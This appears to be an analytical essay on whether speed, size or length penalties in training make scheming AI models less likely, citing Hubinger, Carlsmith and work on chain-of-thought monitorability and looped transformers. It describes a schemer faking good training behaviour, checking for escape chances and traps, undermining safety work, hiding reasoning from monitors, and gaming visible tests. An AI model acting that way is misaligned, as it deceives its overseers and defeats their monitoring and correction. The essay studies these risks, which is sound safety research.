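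Hubinger answered that building in a separate policy for each task takes too many gates when there are enough tasks. If each built-in policy takes 1,000 gates and a general learner takes 10 million, the learner needs fewer gates once there are more than 10,000 tasks. His example was finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. It is hard to imagine a better method than moving downhill step by step, and storing every answer would be hopeless. The commenter agreed that a table of stored answers would do worse on an unlimited range of inputs, but still expected the best solution to use good built-in rules instead of a general search.

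The two also disagreed for a time because they had different penalties in mind. The commenter at first argued that the smallest circuit and the fastest program should be much the same, but later withdrew this claim. A giant table can be fast if only depth matters, but it needs a great many gates. The choice of penalty can determine whether learning is likely to appear, because a penalty on size discourages large tables and may make a learner the better option, while a penalty on depth alone can leave the table ahead.

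Even if the smallest circuit were honest, it might perform too poorly to use. Hubinger's example is a model that predicts how spheres bounce around inside a box. In the training data, spheres collide only with their near neighbours. With 1,000 spheres, a circuit that can handle a collision between any two needs 499,500 checks. If each sphere has ten neighbours, a circuit that checks only those needs 5,000. Both fit the training data, so a penalty on size strongly favours the second, which fails once the spheres start to mix. A short program with a loop could check every pair without storing 499,500 copies of the rule. More varied training data would help, but the data would then have to provide much of the pressure towards general solutions that a simplicity prior provides by itself.

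Hubinger also sees a warning in *double descent*, a pattern in how networks of different sizes perform on new data. As size increases, performance first improves, then worsens until roughly the point where the network is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then improves again. Choosing the smallest network that fits the data would therefore mean choosing one near the worst point. One reader objected that these experiments usually vary a network's width, which hardly changes how long it takes to run. The objection is good if speed means depth, but a wider network does more operations, so the warning still applies to a penalty on size.

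Human behaviour is weak evidence about whether a size penalty prevents deception. The conjecture that it does covers only tasks that do not require deception, and human ancestors often gained from deceiving rivals and detecting their lies. The existence of dishonest people therefore does not refute the conjecture, and honest people support it only weakly.

The brain is more relevant to step 1 of Hubinger's argument. Natural selection penalized neural tissue and still produced an animal that learns most of what it knows, rather than one with a fixed response to every situation built in. But the size penalty may not be the reason. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits of information. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons has about 10,000 connections, as Feldman estimates, the genome has less than one bit for every 100,000 connections. The genome could not have specified a complete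 set of built-in policies at that level of detail, however much neural tissue an animal could supply with energy.

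## Whether training charges a model for size or for runtime

Natural selection could penalize brain size because some animals had larger brains than others. Training can't penalize a network's size in this way, because developers fix the number of layers and parameters in advance and training changes only the parameters' values. A dense network therefore performs the same number of operations per forward pass throughout training. Setting a parameter to zero saves no computation, because the chip still multiplies by it.

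### Priors in a network of fixed size

Some critics conclude that speed priors have nothing to do with neural networks. Nora Belrose, who co-wrote a 2024 essay against one of the main arguments for expecting scheming, argued this to Hubinger in the discussion that followed. She said that speed priors and circuit priors compare programs or circuits of different sizes, while training searches over the parameters of a single circuit whose structure, size and runtime never change. Hubinger replied that it is trivially easy to restrict the math to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so. Belrose did not see how and asked for an example.

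Hubinger also said that he had once thought a circuit prior might rule out deceptive alignment but no longer did. He had come to expect more from experiments than from theory.

A network of fixed size can have a prior. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives the example of a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, the network always sorts by colour, although sorting by shape would have fitted the training data equally well. He also describes work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared ordinary training with drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that performed well. The two methods produced particular solutions with fairly similar probabilities, which suggests that training tends to find whatever behaviour the largest share of good parameter settings produces.

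Neither example involves a preference for speed, though, because sorting by colour and sorting by shape take the same number of operations on the same network. Belrose's objection therefore succeeds against a literal speed prior, in which each additional operation makes a solution less likely.

A prior over finished networks may also explain only part of what training does. Hubinger pointed out that copies of the language model BERT, trained further on the same data, sometimes performed very differently on new kinds of test. If chance events early in training determine the final model, training could produce a schemer even though a more efficient honest model exists. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that such events matter little, but took both possibilities seriously.

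### A limit on computation

An intermediate view is that a fixed network has a simplicity prior with a limit on runtime. On this view, training can find any solution that fits into the available layers, but is more likely to find simple ones.

Unlike a penalty on every step, a limit on serial steps affects a schemer only when the honest solution leaves too few steps for scheming. Suppose that a network can perform 10,000 steps in series and that a schemer needs ten more steps than an honest solution. If the honest solution needs 9,000, the schemer fits within the limit and loses nothing. If the honest solution needs 9,995, the schemer has to give up five steps of useful work, and its performance may fall. Training can then favour the honest solution because it scores better.

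The same competition can occur within a layer, where units used for a scheme cannot also be used for the task. This is an opportunity cost, like the one that may explain why mental effort feels unpleasant. The opportunity cost depends on whether the network has spare capacity. Carlsmith mentions AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's observation that current models do not fit their training data perfectly. Such models could presumably use any capacity that a scheme took up.

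Developers pay for a model's operations, even if training does not penalize the network for them. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a speed prior arises naturally from developers' budgets. With a fixed amount of computing, doubling the computation in each episode (one attempt at a task during training) halves the number of episodes the model can learn from. Developers therefore have a reason to give a model no more thinking time than it needs. Their choice among designs resembles natural selection on brain size more closely than anything within a training run does, but the budget limits the model's total computation, whether it is used for honest thinking or scheming.

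Hubinger expects this pressure to weaken as developers build larger models, according to Carlsmith. A larger model has more computation available, so it can run a simpler but slower algorithm.

The post on the combined prior proposes a way to make the limit work more like a penalty on every step. Developers would start with very little thinking time, train the model, and add a small amount of time only if it performed badly. The honest solution would fit within the limit first, because a schemer has to solve the same task and also scheme. This works only if the increments are small, since spare steps could leave room for scheming. If developers add 100 steps at a time, and the honest solution is equally likely to finish anywhere within the last increment, at least ten spare steps remain in 90% of cases.

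### The schemer's extra work

Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning into three parts. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. It has to check whether it could now escape human control, and whether an apparent opportunity is a trap set by its developers. Some schemers would also have to work out how to undermine safety work during training without being caught.

He thinks the first part is probably easy for a capable model and the other two are harder. A murderer asked about the night of the crime has to invent an account and keep it consistent, while an innocent person can answer from memory. Humans often deceive each other anyway, and an adult can easily fool a child, so the effort depends on how capable the schemer is compared with whoever is watching.

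*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three simplified programs that would all perform equally well in training.

| Program | What it stores | What it works out in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | A goal close to the one training rewards | How to achieve that goal |
| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal | That it should do well in training, what training rewards, and how to achieve it |
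| Fast deceptive | Both goals and a test for whether training is over | The result of the test, then how to achieve the goal that applies |

The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so it ranks below the honest one however one weighs speed against simplicity. The simple deceptive program is shorter but slower than the honest one. Whether a prior favours the simple deceptive program or the honest one depends on how heavily it penalizes storing a fact, which adds length, relative to deriving it again, which adds runtime.

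The post argues that storing a fact is usually more efficient than deriving it again, because a search also has to consider wrong candidates. It cites chess programs, where a few years of better rules of thumb are worth an exponential increase in computing power. The argument assumes a substantial penalty on runtime. If storage is heavily penalized and runtime barely is, deriving the fact again becomes the better choice, which favors the simple deceptive program.

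Penalizing runtime can also make a model's goals worse. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that although such a penalty discourages a model from searching for plans, it favours goals that are quick to evaluate if the model searches anyway. For example, checking that a program passes a few visible tests takes less computation than checking that it is correct. A model trained with this penalty might learn to aim for passing the tests rather than for correctness, which would be a flaw even if the model never schemed.

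### Carlsmith's estimate at the brain's prices

Carlsmith estimates that a schemer takes ten extra steps, which add 0.1% to its computation, and saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. The added percentage of computation is at least 1,000 times the saved percentage of parameters, so speed counts against scheming unless training favors a 1% saving in parameters more than 1,000 times as strongly as a 1% saving in computation.

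The brain's energy use gives one possible way to weigh size against runtime. In a brain that uses 350 kilocalories a day, having 0.0001% less tissue saves 0.00035 kilocalories. If the brain's owner thinks hard for two hours a day, and this raises the brain's energy use by 5% during that time, the hard thought uses about 1.5 extra kilocalories. Thinking for 0.1% longer then adds 0.0015 kilocalories, only about four times the saving. If hard thought raises energy use by just 1%, the additional thinking uses 0.0003 kilocalories, which is slightly less than the saving, so the comparison slightly favors the schemer.

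But Carlsmith's ten steps take place inside one forward pass, so they correspond to activity within a short interval, which the brain's energy use does penalize. In the rat cortex example, activity uses 60% of the energy, so 0.1% more activity raises total energy use by 0.06%, which is still 600 times the saving.

| Exchange rate | Loss from extra steps | Gain from a simpler goal | Loss ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|
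| Equal weight for each percentage, as in Carlsmith's comparison | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| Brain's energy, steps within one pass | 0.06% | 0.0001% | 600 |
| Brain's energy, longer thinking that adds 5% | 0.0004% | 0.0001% | 4 |
| Brain's energy, longer thinking that adds 1% | 0.00008% | 0.0001% | 0.8 |

Weighting size and runtime as the brain's energy use does greatly weakens the argument if a model schemes in a long chain of thought, but hardly weakens it if the model schemes within a single forward pass. This weighting reverses the argument only at the low end of the estimates of how much energy hard thought uses. A penalty on parameters alone would reverse it in every case, because any saving in size would outweigh any loss of time.

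These ratios depend heavily on guesses about the schemer. If checking for a chance to escape takes 100 steps instead of ten, every loss in the table is ten times larger. Carlsmith also considers his estimate of how many parameters the simpler goal saves generous, and mentions other rough calculations that put it at only about 100. In a trillion-parameter model, that would make the gain 10,000 times smaller, and the loss would be about 8,000 times the gain even in the last row.

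### Parameters, memory and slack

The table assumes that scheming takes time but no additional parameters. Carlsmith doubts this, because the extra reasoning may need parameters of its own. In a layer 10,000 units wide, a single unit has about 10,000 incoming and 10,000 outgoing connections, or 20,000 parameters. Fifty units devoted to scheming would cancel the million parameters that the simpler goal saves, and with more than fifty, a penalty on size would count against the schemer too.

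A capable model may not need dedicated units, however, because it already has to plan and to predict what people want, and a schemer could use the same machinery for its own goal. A commenter on the post about the combined prior questioned whether training produces a planner that works equally well with any goal. The post's author replied that a goal spread across many rules of thumb would take up more space, which would strengthen the case against the deceptive programs. That reply is convincing only if the honest model's goal takes up less space than the schemer's, but an honest model may also consist of many rules of thumb.

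Carlsmith discusses a related "not-your-passion" argument that honest models have an advantage. He imagines two people stacking bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other for a distant payment. The first may develop better habits and a better eye for bricks. If an honest model similarly performs better with the same amount of machinery, penalizing size would favour honesty. Carlsmith finds the argument speculative and gives it little weight.

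A schemer could also avoid some of the repeated reasoning by storing its conclusion that it should do well in training. This would take up parameters, perhaps about as many as a goal does. Training might then keep the conclusion, because it produces good behaviour, and discard the goal that led to it. The model would no longer be scheming in any useful sense. Whether there is a chance to escape is harder to store, because the answer can change.

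Memory that persists between episodes would further weaken the speed argument. If a model reasons through its scheme once and uses the result in 1,000 episodes, the loss per episode falls from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the same as the gain from the simpler goal. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* therefore recommends against giving models such memory. Carlsmith notes that a stored conclusion still takes up space, but training may penalize space in an external memory much less than space in a network's weights.

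All of these differences may be too small to affect training. Carlsmith calls the tolerance for imperfect solutions "slack", and suggests that the size of a model's scratchpad, or the point at which developers stop training, could easily matter more than 0.1% of its computation. For instance, raising a reasoning allowance from 10,000 to 11,000 tokens adds about 100 times as much computation as the scheme uses. His overall estimate leaves a substantial chance that the speed argument fails. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model with coherent goals and an understanding of its own training, if developers use standard methods.

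### Charging for tokens

Training can charge for the number of steps even though it cannot charge for the operations in a fixed forward pass. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers who want shorter chains of thought can subtract a *length penalty*:

reward = score for the answer − price per token × number of tokens

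Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each token subtracts 0.00001 from the score. A correct answer then scores 0.90 if it uses 10,000 tokens and 0.98 if it uses 2,000. Another 1,000 tokens of reasoning are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least one percentage point.

Other designs compare several attempts at the same problem and reward the shorter correct ones, so hard problems can still have long answers. A token budget stops the model at a set number of tokens and, like the limit on layers, has no effect on answers that finish early.

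Some developers let users control the length of a model's chain of thought without penalizing length in training. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* describes how Qwen, a Chinese family of models whose weights anyone can download, learned to reason. After reinforcement learning on difficult problems with checkable answers, the developers used examples to train the model to skip the chain of thought whenever certain tags appeared in its instructions. This teaches the model when to skip the chain of thought, but does not reward a short one more than a long one.

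A length penalty discourages longer runtime, which adds little to the brain's energy use. It ignores model size, since a model ten times as large gets the same penalty for 10,000 tokens, but greater size adds heavily to the brain's energy use. The human brain is therefore close to the worst available example of what a length penalty would produce.

The penalty could still discourage scheming in a chain of thought. In this example, a scheme that takes 200 additional tokens lowers the reward by 0.002. But answer lengths also vary for many other reasons. If their standard deviation is 2,000 tokens and both models always answer correctly, it would take about 800 attempts by each model to distinguish the schemer's average reward from the honest model's with reasonable confidence. A large training run includes far more than 800 attempts, so the signal is weak but may still be detectable. Detecting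 it takes many more attempts if some answers are wrong.

Carlsmith lists several ways to make scheming harder, including time pressure, limited computing, better traps, and making models plan in text that people can read. He warns that such measures must not make models much less competitive, and that some amount to using less capable models. Limiting time or computing can also conflict with making models plan in readable text, because a model that has to write less leaves people less to read.

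*Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, meaning that a person or another system can more reliably tell from them what the model is doing. Bakker and Anwar (2026) provide more direct evidence about compression in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They worked with three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, one of which was training for a shorter chain of thought. They explain that reasoning can keep everything the model needs for the task and still lose information that a monitor needs.

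Their remedy rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

If a model's answers are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, a reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which an answer will be. The model's reasoning provides the full bit if it always reveals whether the answer is harmful, and none if it reveals nothing about this. The objective covers the whole output, so developers don't have to decide in advance which kinds of harm to look for. Training on it made all three models easier to monitor, and it also helped with models whose reasoning had not been damaged.

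These experiments test how much a reader can learn from the reasoning, not whether a length penalty makes a model less deceptive. No published experiment seems to have tested the latter. A shorter chain of thought with no sign of a scheme could come from an honest model, or from a schemer that has stopped writing its scheme down.

### Reasoning without tokens

A penalty on tokens penalizes computation only if a model has to write in order to think. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how this is changing at OpenAI by measuring how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control what it contains. Both abilities would help a model hide its reasoning, though the researchers call them imperfect proxies for how hard that reasoning is to monitor.

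Models got better at reasoning without writing as the underlying model's *perplexity* fell. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Some changes to the network's design also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Wang and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

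draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity consistently comes with more ability to reason without writing. Perplexity has also begun to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of data from its own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. If the relationship holds, models are becoming able to do more within a few tokens at a growing rate, without any length penalty pushing them to.

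Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates, in tokens, how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out. The researchers gave the older reasoning model o3-mini eight attempts at each question and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. They then had newer models answer without a chain of thought, and estimated the number of o3-mini tokens at which each model's success rate falls to 50%. A model with an estimate of 1,000 tokens would, without written reasoning, solve about half of the problems that take o3-mini 1,000 tokens, and fewer of the longer ones. A length penalty would not apply to this unwritten reasoning.

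Developers can also add computation to each token. A *looped* transformer sends its intermediate results through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If the dense model with 100 billion parameters runs all its layers four times, it performs 800 billion operations per token instead of 200 billion. It then does as much computation in 2,500 tokens as it previously did in 10,000. At the rate used above, the charge falls from 0.1 to 0.025, although the total number of operations is the same.

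Looping also leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a penalty on size would be the same with or without it. Only a penalty on compute per step or on total operations would change.

Looped models became a safety concern in 2026, after The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this design. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a guess that Astra runs three or four loops. Huginn, the deepest looped transformer in the academic literature, was trained with up to 32 loops and run with up to 64. More loops seem to bring diminishing returns. The same post cites small experiments by Saunshi and colleagues (2025) in which accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, so each doubling of depth added about the same amount.

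It is unclear how much looping has to do with Astra's unwritten reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which Astra did well on multi-step reasoning problems, in one study without any chain of thought. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, remains within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

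Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, thinks the loops are not the reason for the shorter chain of thought. In an article that 华尔街见闻 published in Chinese as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, he argues that stronger models need less scratch text because they make fewer mistakes and go back less often to correct them. Within OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 family, Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was hiding its reasoning. This is a good reason not to treat a short chain of thought as evidence of concealment, but it does not make the missing computation easier to monitor, because a reader of the text cannot tell whether the model skipped a step it no longer needed or took the step without writing it down.

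The effect of a length penalty therefore depends on how much reasoning the model can do within a single pass. If it can do little, it has to write out a long scheme and is penalized for every token. If it can do a lot, the penalty encourages it to move any reasoning there, including honest reasoning. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* explores designs that vary the amount of computation inside the model so that more of the reasoning has to appear as text. The paper also considers simply training a small model to reason at great length, but describes this as unlikely to work.

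A penalty on total operations would remove the incentive to replace tokens with loops:

reward = score for the answer − price per operation × operations per token × number of tokens

If a model performs a fixed number of operations per token, a runtime penalty is a penalty on output length with a different weight. The two otherwise differ only when the model can choose how many loops to run, or when developers compare models with different designs. Even then, a runtime penalty would not affect a scheme that fits into operations the model performs anyway.

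To separate these possibilities, researchers could give copies of one model a hidden goal and train some with a penalty on tokens, some with a penalty on operations and some with neither. They would have to test whether each copy still pursued the goal when it had an opportunity, since training might change a copy's written reasoning without changing its behaviour.
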